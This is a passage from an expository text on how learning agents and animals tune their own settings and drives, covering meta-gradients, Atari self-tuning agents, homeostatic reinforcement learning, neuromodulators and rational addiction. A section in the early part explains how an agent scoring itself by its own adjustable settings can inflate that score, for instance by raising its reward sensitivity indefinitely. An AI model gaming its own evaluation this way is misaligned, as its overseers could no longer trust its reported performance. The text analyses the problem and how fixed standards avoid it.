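We can work this out for the earlier example in which exploring pays 1 immediately and the task pays 2 after seven steps, so that the task is worth 2γ⁷. Let the agent choose the task with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), starting from θ = 0. With a learning rate of 1, its average policy-gradient update is

θ′ = θ + P(1 − P)(2γ⁷ − 1)

At γ = 0.9, the task is worth 0.96, slightly less than exploring, so θ′ is −0.011 and the agent shifts slightly away from the task. The derivative of θ′ with respect to γ is 0.25 × 14γ⁶, or 1.86. Suppose the outer loop scores behaviour with a reference discount factor of 0.99, at which the task is worth 0.86 more than exploring. The derivative of the score with respect to θ′ is then about 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.22. The meta-gradient is the product of the two derivatives, 0.40, so a step size of 0.1 raises γ to 0.94. The task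 is now worth 1.30, so the next inner update shifts the agent towards it.

Xu and colleagues' full method can also keep a fading record of how η affected earlier updates. They turned this off in their Atari experiments, so the outer loop used only the effect of the latest update.

### Scores that the agent can inflate

The reference settings in J′ must stay fixed. If the agent in the example evaluated its behaviour with its own γ of 0.9, exploring would score slightly higher than doing the task. The chain-rule term would be −0.02, which by itself would make the agent even more short-sighted. But γ would also affect the score directly, because a higher γ assigns a higher value to the same behaviour. This adds a much larger second term, 3.70, so the outer loop would raise γ. That helps in this example, but the outer loop would also raise γ in a task where patience brought no benefit, as long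 as delayed rewards were positive.

Drive weights create the same problem for the perturbation method. If the usual two-action agent tries raising its curiosity weight from 1 to 1.2, its average reward falls from 1.73 to 1.69 when measured with the original weights but rises to 1.75 when measured with the new ones. An outer loop that measured reward with the new weights would keep the change.

Reward sensitivity is even easier to inflate:

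| Reward sensitivity | Average by the original standard | Average in the agent's own rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 200 |

The first increase improves the agent's choices, but the second only raises the number in the last column. An outer loop that maximised that number would keep making increases indefinitely. The agent would repeat the hedonistic agent's mistake without planning to cheat, simply by keeping changes that seem to work.

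Schweighofer and Doya avoid this because their averages use the reward as it arrives, which β, γ and the learning rate can't rescale. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition*, explicitly separate the discounted reward that the learner maximises from the overall goal of the task, which determines which settings survive. In all these methods, changing a drive doesn't change the standard used to judge the results, because a designer has set that standard and the agent can't alter it. The designer still has to use judgment in choosing it. Xu and colleagues say the reference settings should ideally represent the agent's true objective, but that in practice one selects reasonable values.

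### Self-tuning agents on Atari

Xu and colleagues added meta-gradients to IMPALA, a DeepMind agent, and trained it on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. Besides γ, they tuned λ, which controls how much the agent relies on the rewards it observes rather than on its own estimates of value. The table gives median scores across the games, relative to human performance, with play starting from positions that people had reached.

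| Settings tuned by the agent | Fixed or reference γ of 0.99 | Fixed or reference γ of 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144% | 212% |
| λ | 157% | 214% |
| γ | 233% | 268% |
| γ and λ | 222% | 293% |

Raising the fixed γ by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 provided much of the benefit, increasing the median score by 68 points. Tuning γ automatically raised the median further, even with the worse reference value. Tuning λ alone had little effect in this test and slightly lowered scores in a second test that began each game with a random series of idle moves.

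Changing γ during training also makes the agent's existing value estimates out of date, because they were learned under the old γ. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the agent's networks the current settings as an input. Without that input, the version with a reference γ of 0.995 scored 183%, worse than the agent that tuned nothing.

They also let γ vary from state to state in a small prediction problem. Half the states gave a reliable reward of 0.1, and the other half gave random rewards that averaged zero. The method learned a high γ in the reliable states and a low γ in the random ones, where looking further ahead mostly added noise.

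Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, extended the approach from two settings to as many as 21. IMPALA learns by reducing a weighted sum of three losses, for its value estimates, its choice of actions and its randomness. Their agent tunes all three weights along with γ, λ and a setting that corrects for slightly out-of-date experience. The outer loop uses the original loss with fixed weights, plus a penalty for changing the policy too abruptly. The agent sets each loss weight to a fraction of its fixed value, between 0 and 1, so it can't raise the weight above that value.

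After 200 million frames per game, the median Atari score was 243% with IMPALA and 364% with the full version. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the average score rose from 217 to 389. Only part of the Atari gain came from self-tuning, because the full version also learned extra policies as practice tasks, and these helped even with fixed settings. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that a person must still choose the agent's outer loss and starting values, but they found the agent less sensitive to such choices than IMPALA, which supports the practical answer to the regress.

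### Learning the learning rule

An outer loop can learn much more than a few numbers. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network with memory on many short gambling tasks. In one set, the network chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of paying out could change. In episodes with more frequent changes, it behaved as if it had a higher learning rate, and it outperformed a standard learning rule with the best fixed rate. It had learned to use its memory to get the effect of an adjustable learning rate, without being given one.

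Later work replaced the learning formula itself with a learned one. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes an update rule that was trained only on toy problems but worked to some extent on Atari games. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) took this much further, using a neural network, called a meta-network, to compute the loss that an agent learns from. The meta-network started with random weights, so its learning rule was random at first. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learned with this shared rule, and meta-gradients adjusted the meta-network to improve the agents' performance.

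The agents also made predictions with no predefined meaning, and the outer loop determined how they used them. Some of these predictions anticipated large rewards and how random the agent's own future choices would be. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, matched or outperformed the best existing methods on several benchmarks. It also worked in environments that were not used to discover it, and it improved when Oh and colleagues used a larger and more varied set of environments to discover it. The outer loop developed the rule on a population of agents, and researchers then gave it to others, so an agent that learns with the finished rule is not redesigning its own drives.

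It is less clear which way of learning such rules is best. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), Goldie, Wang and colleagues noted a severe lack of comparisons between approaches.

### Reinforcing how strongly to reinforce

A learner can also tune itself using only reward and punishment. The philosophers Torsell and Barrett (2024), in *Learning How to Learn by Self-Tuning Reinforcement*, developed a model of this to explain a 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow gave eight rhesus monkeys 344 problems. In each, the monkey chose repeatedly between two new objects, one of which always covered food. At first, the monkeys learned each problem gradually. By the end, they were right about 97% of the time on the second try, which means they had learned to stay with an object that worked and switch from one that didn't.

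In Torsell and Barrett's model, the learner draws a ball from an urn that starts each problem with one ball for each object. It adds *i* balls of the chosen kind after a success and removes *j* after a failure, where both numbers can be fractions. With *i* = 1 and *j* = 0.25, it repeats a successful first choice 67% of the time and an unsuccessful one 43% of the time. With *i* = 20 and *j* = 1, the figures are 95% and almost zero. The learner can therefore shift from gradual learning to the monkeys' later strategy just by strengthening its reinforcement. (Another urn determines whether it chooses by object or by position, and carries over from one problem to the next.)

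Punishment is essential to this shift. Half of all first choices are wrong, and a learner that ignores failure still has only a 50% chance of choosing correctly after a wrong one. Even if it always repeated its successes, it would be right on at most 75% of second tries.

In one version of the model, *i* and *j* increase by 0.0004 after every trial, whatever happens. Its average success rate stayed within six percentage points of the monkeys' throughout the experiment. But this version doesn't learn its settings from results. A second version does, by looking at pairs of consecutive trials:

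- If the learner repeats a successful action, *i* rises by 2% if the action succeeds again and falls by 2% if it fails.
- If the learner repeats an unsuccessful action, *j* rises by 2% if the action fails again and falls by 2% if it succeeds.

If the learner switches between choosing by object and choosing by position, the two trials aren't comparable, and *i* and *j* stay the same.

Torsell and Barrett ran this second version 1,000 times, each time on 1,000 problems of ten trials. Over the last 100 problems, it averaged 92.9% correct, close to 95%, the best possible average when the first choice is a guess. In 45 of the runs, the learner learned to choose by position and performed no better than chance. These results show that simple reinforcement can produce the monkeys' change of strategy, but Torsell and Barrett fitted only the automatic version to Harlow's data. Those data are averages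 over all the monkeys, and several ways of increasing *i* and *j* fit them about equally well.

Raising *i* repeatedly doesn't inflate the self-tuning learner's score, because *i* doesn't affect whether there is food under an object. Strong reinforcement could still be a handicap in a different task. If the food moved to the other object partway through a problem, a learner with a high *i* would already have many balls for the old object and might be slow to give it up.

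### Settings that pay now and cost later

An outer loop with a fixed, accurate score can still choose poor settings if it scores them after only a few updates. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied this problem for the learning rate in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. Calculating a meta-gradient can require tracking the learner through many updates, and this may have to be repeated thousands of times, so researchers usually score settings after far fewer updates than the learner will eventually make.

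A learner's error can have two parts. One is jitter from noisy data, which falls quickly when the learning rate is lowered. The other is a slow error that takes hundreds of steps to correct and shrinks faster at a higher learning rate. For example, a learner that has been using a learning rate of 0.5 might have an error of 0.17 from jitter and 0.50 from the slow part. If it keeps the rate at 0.5, the jitter stays at 0.17 and the slow part shrinks by about 1% per step. If it lowers the rate to 0.1, the jitter soon drops to 0.03, but the slow part shrinks by only 0.2% per step.

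| Learning rate | Error after 10 steps | Error after 500 steps | Error after 10 more steps at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

An outer loop with a ten-step horizon would set the rate to 0.1. The better plan is to keep the rate at 0.5 until the slow error is almost gone, then lower it to remove the jitter.

Wu and colleagues analysed a version of this problem with 1,000 dimensions. They found that looking only one step ahead is harmless if there is no noise, or if all parts of the error are equally easy to correct. When there is both noise and uneven difficulty, as in most neural networks, looking one step ahead lowers the learning rate far too quickly. In experiments with real networks, outer loops with a 100-step horizon still set learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. These rates performed much worse than a fixed rate chosen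 by hand, and sometimes learning almost stopped.

The agent that lowers its temperature too soon makes the same kind of error. Xu and colleagues succeeded by looking one update ahead, so that can be enough for some settings. In the discounting example, raising γ helped from the next update, so the short and long term did not conflict.

### Aiming at a later version of the learner

Looking further ahead could fix this, but it takes much more computation. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) proposes a method that takes less. The learner makes, say, ten updates under its current settings, then makes more updates to produce a later version of itself, which serves as a target. The outer loop adjusts the settings so that the first ten updates would have brought the learner closer to this target. The outer loop treats the target as fixed, so it doesn't have to trace the effects of the settings through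 the additional updates.

In the example above, a learner using a rate of 0.1 would have much less slow error after another 500 steps. An outer loop optimised to reduce the slow error that much in the first ten steps would favour a higher rate, even though this would increase the jitter in the short term.

The learner could match its target, a later version of itself, by ceasing to learn. If its settings kept it from changing, the two versions would be identical and the outer loop would find nothing to improve. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) checked for this when training networks to represent images and other signals. The target stayed consistently ahead of the learner, and using it improved the results. This is reassuring for that application, but the problem could still occur in others.

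The target also reflects only what the learner would achieve under current conditions. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) tested bootstrapped meta-gradients on tasks that changed at regular intervals. Performance fell after each change and recovered slowly, even with the best step size for the outer loop. The agent recovered faster when its settings could depend directly on recent rewards. In that case, it learned to adjust its exploration strongly when rewards dropped, much as Khamassi and Tzafestas had programmed their agent to do.

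An agent that faces many similar tasks can instead learn to predict its own progress. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) derives the best learning rate for an agent for which learning takes effort. The rate is higher for harder tasks and for agents with higher discount factors, and it also depends on how well the agent will perform at the end of the task. The agent can't know its final performance in advance, but in simulations over 1,000 tasks it learned to estimate this from earlier tasks and controlled its learning rate better as a result. Such estimates are useful only if the next task resembles the previous ones.

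## How animals raise and lower their drives

Most of the agents so far adjust their settings by rules that engineers wrote. In animals, the rules come mostly from evolution and the body. As a rat's body uses up energy, the rat becomes hungrier without deciding to, and a food pellet becomes worth more to it.

### Reward as a fall in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the needs of the body. Quantities such as blood sugar and temperature each have a set point, the ideal level for the animal. Total need measures how far the body is from all its set points. (Keramati and Gutkin call this distance "drive", but here a drive is a source of motivation.) The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces total need:

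reward = need before − need after

Suppose the animal lacks only food, and its need is the square of its deficit. If it is 4 units short, one unit of food lowers its need from 16 to 9, so the reward is 7. If it is 1 unit short, the same food lowers its need from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1. At the set point, another unit raises its need from 0 to 1, so eating it is a punishment.

The same formula makes the animal cautious. At a deficit of 4, two units of food for certain are worth 16 − 4 = 12. An even chance of four units or nothing provides the same amount on average but is worth only 8.

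With several needs, the general formula is

total need = (sum of each deficit to the power n)^(1/m)

Keramati and Gutkin want needs to compete because, for instance, calcium deprivation reduces animals' appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Adding up the squared deficits would make the value of food independent of thirst, so they require n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single deficit still produces a drive equal to its square, but a second deficit reduces the reward for correcting the first. An animal that is 2 units short of food and has enough water gets a reward of 3 from one unit of food. If it is also 3 units short of water, the food is worth only 0.8, while a unit of water is worth 4.2.

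Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to its set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. With separate time steps, the reason is easy to see. Each reward is the difference between two successive levels of need, so most of the terms combine:

total discounted reward = need at the start − (1 − γ) × (discounted total of later needs)

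The animal can't change its initial need, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing its later needs. For example, an animal with a deficit of 4 might remove it at once, for a reward of 16, or first let it grow to 8, for a punishment of 48, and remove it one step later, for a reward of 64. At γ = 0.9, the delayed route is worth −48 + 0.9 × 64 = 9.6, so the animal prefers to eat at once. At γ = 1, both routes are worth 16, and the animal has no reason to avoid the delayed route, though it is more dangerous.

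Hunger changes how much food is worth to an animal, but not the standard the animal uses to value it. If a fed animal and a hungry one have the same formula, a unit of food is worth 7 to either of them at a deficit of 4. They differ only in their current deficits. Changing a set point, n or m would change the standard. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution sets these numbers.

An animal also has to judge food before digesting it. In the model, it uses taste and smell to estimate the food's effect on its body, and the proof holds only if these estimates are right on average. In an experiment that supports this part of the theory, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount directly to their stomachs. Yet the same total amount of water satisfied them whichever way it arrived. The theory explains the appeal of saccharin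 similarly, since its taste leads animals to expect calories that it doesn't contain.

### Wanting without relearning

An animal may learn the value of a cue in one bodily state and meet the cue again in another. If it has stored only a number for the cue, as in the learning rules described earlier, that number will be out of date, and the animal would have to try the food or drink again before its behaviour changed.

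Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. Whenever one metal lever appeared with a sound, rats got a squirt of salt solution through a tube in the mouth. The solution was three times as salty as seawater, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing.

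After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that mimic the signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their responses to the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, they again found the salt lever partly repulsive.

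Berridge and others use the term "incentive salience" for this kind of wanting, which draws an animal to a cue and can change separately from how much the animal likes the reward. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, model it by leaving the learned value alone and adjusting it when the animal meets the cue. The adjustment depends on a number, κ, that reflects the state of the body:

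wanting = κ × learned value, or

wanting = learned value + log κ

When κ is 1, wanting equals the learned value in both versions. Multiplication suits a reward that becomes more or less attractive, but it can't explain the salt experiment. If the lever's learned value is −1.3, multiplying by a κ of 5 gives a wanting of −6.5, which would make the lever more repulsive. Adding log 5, or 1.6, gives 0.3, so the rat approaches. A negative κ would also reverse the sign, but it would turn the worst of several salty drinks into the best, whereas addition keeps them in the same order.

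κ resembles a drive weight more than reward sensitivity, because each need has its own. Sodium deficiency raises κ for salt cues and leaves it alone for sugar cues. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, cells in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward circuitry, responded to a salt cue as strongly as to a sugar cue once the rats were short of sodium. Again, the rats had not yet tasted salt in their new state. (Amphetamine, too, increased the cells' response to a sugar cue without new learning.)

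The model has no rule for how large κ should be for a given deficit. Homeostatic reinforcement learning can supply one, if the animal remembers that the lever predicts salt and works out what salt would do for its body now. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning* includes a version that predicts outcomes this way, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to how the brain might adjust learned values to bodily state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the brain's response to salt.

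The role of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is less certain. Zhang and colleagues expect it to help turn bodily states into wanting, especially in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine cells' responses to salt depended on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens with a drug had no effect on salt appetite, although it affected how much water the animals drank. Dopamine there may be necessary for only some drives.

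### Dopamine and the speed of action

Hungry rats do everything faster, including things that don't bring them food. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, explain why this can be worthwhile. In their model, an animal chooses how long to take over each action as well as which action to perform. Acting quickly takes effort, but acting slowly delays everything else the animal could be doing. If R is the average reward per second and τ is the time the action takes, the cost that depends on speed is

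(vigour cost)/τ + R × τ

The second term is an opportunity cost, the reward that the animal typically gives up by being busy for τ seconds. In tasks that pay after a certain number of actions, whatever their timing, the total cost is lowest at

τ = √(vigour cost / R)

With a vigour cost of 1 and an average reward of 0.25 per second, the animal should take 2 seconds to perform an action. If the average reward rises to 1 per second, it should take 1 second. Hunger makes food more valuable, which raises the average reward, so the animal loses more by spending time on anything else. A hungry rat should therefore groom faster as well, to get back to pressing the lever for food.

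Niv and colleagues propose that tonic dopamine, the slowly changing background level, carries the value of R. This would let an animal speed up as soon as its circumstances change, before it learns new values for its actions. It would also explain why rats with damage to dopamine cells press levers more slowly. Niv and colleagues simulated the damage with a 60% reduction in the R that the animal uses, which makes the best time for each press 58% longer. As in real experiments, the simulated rats pressed much less when each pellet required many presses, but only slightly less when one press was enough. In the model, each press slows down just as much in both cases, but rats that need only one press per pellet spend most of the session eating, which hides the slower pressing.

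Short bursts of dopamine seem to have a different effect. In one experiment, rats could climb a barrier to get four pellets or take an easier path to get one. Hungry rats usually climbed, but rats with dopamine damage preferred the single pellet. Niv and colleagues suggest that the damage weakened the bursts that signal rewards during learning. If the effort of climbing offsets the value of two pellets, climbing is normally worth 4 − 2 = 2, compared with 1 for the easy path. If the signals are half as strong, climbing is worth 2 − 2 = 0 and the easy path 0.5. The preference reverses because the damage weakens the reward signals but doesn't reduce the effort. On this account, a rat should still climb on its first attempt after the damage, though more slowly, and switch to the easy path over the next few attempts.

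The link between dopamine and vigour is well supported, but the opportunity-cost explanation is less so. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the explanation on healthy people in two tasks that required effort, and found that dopamine's effect on vigour was separate from the effect of opportunity cost. Tonic dopamine may therefore set the pace of action without representing the average reward. Niv and colleagues also do not specify how the dopamine level would come to match that average. A running total of dopamine bursts could provide the match, but it would respond too late when an animal first becomes hungry.

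### Weighing gains against costs

Dopamine may also affect how much the gains from an action count relative to its costs. In the OpAL* model, which Jaskir and Frank published in 2023, an agent learns two scores for each action. One, G, grows when outcomes are better than expected, and the other, N, grows when they are worse. The agent chooses by softmax according to

(1 + d) × G − (1 − d) × N

where d represents the dopamine level at the time of the choice. Suppose action A has G = 3 and N = 2, while B has G = 2 and N = 0.8. At d = 0, B is slightly better, at 1.2 against 1. At d = 0.5, A is better, at 3.5 against 2.6. At d = −0.5, B wins by a wider margin.

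OpAL* raises d when the environment has been rich in rewards and lowers it when rewards have been rare. It does this because G better separates the best actions from the good ones when most actions are well rewarded, while N better separates the bad from the worst when most actions fail. In Jaskir and Frank's simulations, agents that adjusted this balance collected more reward than agents with a fixed one. The agent doesn't choose d, which follows its estimate of how often actions are rewarded.

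### Doya's four neuromodulators

Dopamine is one of four major neuromodulators, chemicals that small groups of cells release across much of the brain. This reach means they could adjust settings for the whole brain at once. In 2002, Doya proposed that each of the four carries or controls a different quantity in reinforcement learning. *Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes the proposal and some of the research that followed.

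| Neuromodulator | Doya's proposal | Later findings and theories |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error | Bursts of activity match prediction errors |
| Serotonin | Discount factor (γ) | Stimulating serotonin cells makes animals wait longer for rewards |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature (β) | Bursts may favour the best action, and background activity may favour exploration |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate | Helps animals learn from new sensory input, and may signal expected uncertainty |

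The proposal has been most successful for dopamine, although researchers still debate whether dopamine causes this learning. Several laboratories have confirmed the link between serotonin and waiting. The evidence on noradrenaline is harder to reconcile with a single setting, because bursts of noradrenaline and its background level seem to push β in opposite directions.

#### Methylphenidate and changing odds

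An animal or person should learn faster when the world changes often. Slower learning is better when the world is stable, because it reduces the effect of a lucky win or an unlucky loss on what the learner expects.

*Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* (Cook, Swart and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a drug could help people adjust their learning rate to how often the odds change. Each of 102 people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green box, once after taking 20 mg of methylphenidate and once after a placebo. Each colour's chance of winning stayed the same for 50 to 60 trials in stable phases and changed every 10 to 30 trials in volatile ones. Learning rates in volatile phases, relative to stable ones, were higher with methylphenidate than with the placebo. The drug therefore made people better at matching their learning rate to the situation, rather than just making them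 learn faster.

The benefit was limited. People chose the more promising box 69% of the time with or without the drug. They also saw advice about which box to choose, whose reliability changed over time, and the drug had no significant effect on how they learned to use it. Methylphenidate increases the effects of both dopamine and noradrenaline, so the experiment can't show which of them was responsible. Either way, it suggests that acetylcholine isn't the only neuromodulator that affects the learning rate. (Schweighofer and Doya had themselves suggested that dopamine carries the two reward averages in their algorithm for tuning settings.)

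#### Serotonin and learning rate

In *An effect of serotonergic stimulation on learning rates for rewards*, Iigaya, Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that serotonin also affects the learning rate. They reanalysed an experiment in which mice chose between two ports, one with a 40% chance of providing new water on each trial and the other with a 10% chance. The better port changed every 50 to 150 trials. In four of the mice, light from an implanted fibre could activate serotonin cells when the mouse entered one of the ports. Four other mice received the same light, but it had no effect on their serotonin cells.

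An earlier analysis had found that serotonin stimulation did not change which port the mice preferred. Iigaya and colleagues separated the choices by how long the mouse had paused beforehand. After short pauses, the mice mostly repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and switched from one that hadn't. After pauses of more than about seven seconds, their choices reflected many earlier trials, and outcomes that had come with stimulation influenced those choices more than other outcomes did.

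A higher learning rate explained the data better than several alternatives, including that stimulation was rewarding in itself or made the water more rewarding. These comparisons matter because higher reward sensitivity can look like faster learning. But each group had only four mice, and the stimulated mice had an unusually low learning rate without stimulation. Stimulation raised it only to about the level of the other mice, so it may have corrected a deficit instead of producing unusually fast learning.

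This result doesn't rule out a role for serotonin in discounting. We would expect an animal with a higher γ to wait longer for a reward, and serotonin may affect both settings. But the result does count against the idea that each neuromodulator controls one setting of its own.

#### Rats that became less exploratory

In *Regulation of reinforcement learning parameters captures long-term changes in rat behaviour*, Cinotti, Coutureau and colleagues (2024) asked whether animals adjust their own settings as they gain experience, whereas the studies above changed animals' brain chemistry from outside. They gave 24 rats a choice of three levers in 24 daily sessions. The best lever gave a reward 87.5% of the time in easy blocks and 62.5% in hard blocks, while each of the others did so 6.25% and 18.75% of the time. The best lever changed every 24 trials without warning.

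By the end of an easy block, the rats chose the best lever 45% of the time in the first six sessions and 63% of the time in the last six. They also became less likely to leave the best lever just after it had produced a reward. A learning model with fixed settings couldn't reproduce these changes, even when it carried over what it had learned from one day to the next.

Two models that adjusted a setting according to the average reward did much better:

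- In one, the inverse temperature β depended on the average reward. For 22 of the 24 rats, more reward went with a higher β, and so with less random choices.
- In the other, the learning rate depended on the average reward. It increased with reward in 16 rats and decreased in eight.

The first model predicted the rats' individual choices better, but simulations of the second matched their average behaviour slightly more closely. When Cinotti and colleagues compared the simulations rat by rat, they found no significant difference. The study therefore shows that how the rats learned or chose changed with experience, and that average reward could be driving the change, but it doesn't show that the rats' exploration followed average reward.

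In an earlier experiment with the same task, a drug that blocked dopamine receptors made rats explore more but did not affect their learning, which gives some reason to favour β. If tonic dopamine tracks average reward, a run of good results could raise dopamine and make choices less random. This would give dopamine the role that Doya had assigned to noradrenaline. But because the average changes slowly, β could stay high after a familiar action stops producing rewards, and the animal may keep choosing that action for longer than it should.

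### Artificial agents with competing drives

Researchers can use robots and simulated animals to test how such adjustments affect survival. Suppose an agent starts 2 units short of both food and water. At each step it loses one unit of each, then can replace two units of either. If its drive weights are fixed and slightly favor food, it always eats, and after ten steps it is 12 units short of water. If it instead chooses whichever option most reduces the sum of its squared deficits, it alternates between eating and drinking, and neither deficit ever exceeds 4. The second agent keeps both deficits small with the same resources because each need becomes more urgent as the agent neglects it.

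In 2006, Konidaris and Barto described a motivational system for robots that represents goals as drives, keeps their levels on a comparable scale, and lets their priorities adapt during the robot's life. Cos and colleagues (2013) tested a simulated agent in environments where resources were distributed differently. They found that the way the agent's internal state altered its rewards strongly affected how well it adapted and how stable it kept its body. In both systems, the designers wrote the rule that adjusts the drives, and the agent followed it without deciding to.

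An agent can't learn that an extreme bodily state is fatal by trying it, a problem Keramati and Gutkin addressed in simulations. Their agent began 30 units from its set point, knowing nothing, and could move one unit in either direction at each step. A long run of steps away from the set point is unlikely, since even ten in a row has a probability of about 0.1% if the agent chooses at random. Each time the agent steps back, it also returns to a state where it has already been punished for moving away. In a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents, each taking 1,500 steps, the furthest any strayed was 61 units. However, the agents could always step back, whereas an animal that runs out of water may not find any in time.

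## Addiction and the economics of changing one's own cravings

People often know that what they consume today will affect what they want tomorrow. Someone who takes up smoking may foresee the craving that follows, so the decision to smoke is partly a decision about a future drive. Economists disagree about how well people make this decision, and about whether an addict's craving is part of what the addict really wants.

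### Craving that builds with use

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that addicts look ahead and maximise utility by preferences that stay the same. In their model, utility depends on how much of the addictive good a person consumes now (c) and on a stock (S) that past consumption has left behind. The stock changes at the rate

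change in S = c − δS

where δ is the share of the stock that disappears in each period. If the good is harmful, a larger stock makes the person worse off at any given level of use, which is a form of tolerance. It can also increase the benefit of consuming one more unit, which is the craving. (Becker and Murphy also let people pay to run the stock down faster, and people have more reason to do this when the stock is large.)

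Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later. Craving alone doesn't guarantee this, because a larger stock may also make further use more damaging. The condition is

(σ + 2δ) × (increase in craving per unit of stock) > (increase in marginal harm per unit of stock)

Marginal harm is the harm from adding one more unit to the stock, and σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. If σ is 0.1, δ is 0.5 and each unit of stock adds 1 to the craving, the left side is 1.1. Past use then increases current use unless marginal harm rises by 1.1 or more with each unit of stock. Impatient people are more easily addicted because later harm deters them less, so the same good can be addictive for one person and not for another. Becker and Murphy also apply the condition to good habits such as jogging and religion.

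### A two-period example

Suppose a smoker lives for two periods and doesn't discount the future. Half the stock disappears between the periods, and utility in each period is

(4 + S − p)c − c² − 6S

where p is the price. The S in the brackets is the craving, and −6S is the harm. With a price of 2, the smoker will choose c₂ = (2 + S₂)/2 in the second period, when there is no future to consider.

In the first period, one more unit of smoking adds one unit to the later stock. This does 6 units of harm, but it also makes each of the c₂ units smoked later worth 1 more. The smoker therefore increases c₁ until

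2 + S₁ − 2c₁ + (c₂ − 6) = 0

which gives c₁ = (5S₁ − 12)/6, or zero if this is negative.

| Stock at the start | Use if the smoker ignores the future | Use if the smoker looks ahead | Stock in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 8.7 |

At a stock of 6, the smoker replaces exactly what disappears, but this steady state is unstable. If the smoker makes a new two-period plan each period, a stock slightly below 6 shrinks until smoking stops, and a stock slightly above 6 keeps growing. In a fuller version of the model, craving responds less to the stock as the stock grows, so use levels off at a high, stable amount.

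Because the middle state is unstable, few people should consume a small, steady amount of a highly addictive good. Becker and Murphy say that this fits cigarettes and cocaine, while the distribution of alcohol consumption is more continuous. The instability also lets temporary events have permanent effects. Stress or peer pressure may increase someone's use for long enough to carry the stock past the threshold, and the person then stays addicted after the stress has gone. Becker and Murphy cite soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam, most of whom gave them up after returning home, though many did not.

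A permanent price rise reduces a forward-looking smoker's current use more than a temporary one does. Suppose the stock is 6 and the smoker's current use is 3. If the price rises by 3 in the first period only, current use falls to 1, and if it rises by 3 in both periods, current use falls to 0. A rise of 3 in the second period only still cuts current use to 2, because smoking now is less worthwhile for someone who will smoke less later. A smoker who ignores the future doesn't respond to that later rise.

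### Why strong addictions end abruptly

If use today and use tomorrow reinforce each other strongly enough, moderation becomes the worst choice. Suppose a two-day plan is worth

4c₁c₂ − c₁² − c₂² − k(c₁ + c₂)

where use on each day can be anything from 0 to 1 and k is the cost per unit.

| Cost per unit (k) | No use | Half use on both days | Full use on both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
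| 1.1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

A small increase in the cost changes the best plan from full use to none, without passing through anything in between. Becker and Murphy conclude that quitting "cold turkey" doesn't require a weak will. The addict accepts a large loss in the short term for a larger gain later, and may reasonably delay while looking for a less painful method. (They explain binges with a second stock. If the habit of eating builds and fades faster than body weight does, a person can cycle between overeating and dieting.)

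The model can accommodate critics' objection that real addicts are often miserable. In the two-period example, the smoker with a stock of 6 gets a total utility of −41, while someone who starts with no stock gets 1. If the smoker couldn't smoke in either period, the total would be −54. The addict endorses the craving only in the sense that acting on it is the best choice given the stock. The same formula gives the value of every choice, as with Keramati and Gutkin's hungry animal, and only the stock changes. Becker and Murphy compare addicts who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In both cases, they argue, the benefits of the change don't yet exceed its costs.

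### A planner who makes the doer feel guilty

Many people try to restrict their own future choices, which makes little sense if they will follow a consistent plan anyway. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) gives the example of Christmas clubs, savings accounts that for many years paid no interest and made it hard to spend the money before Christmas.

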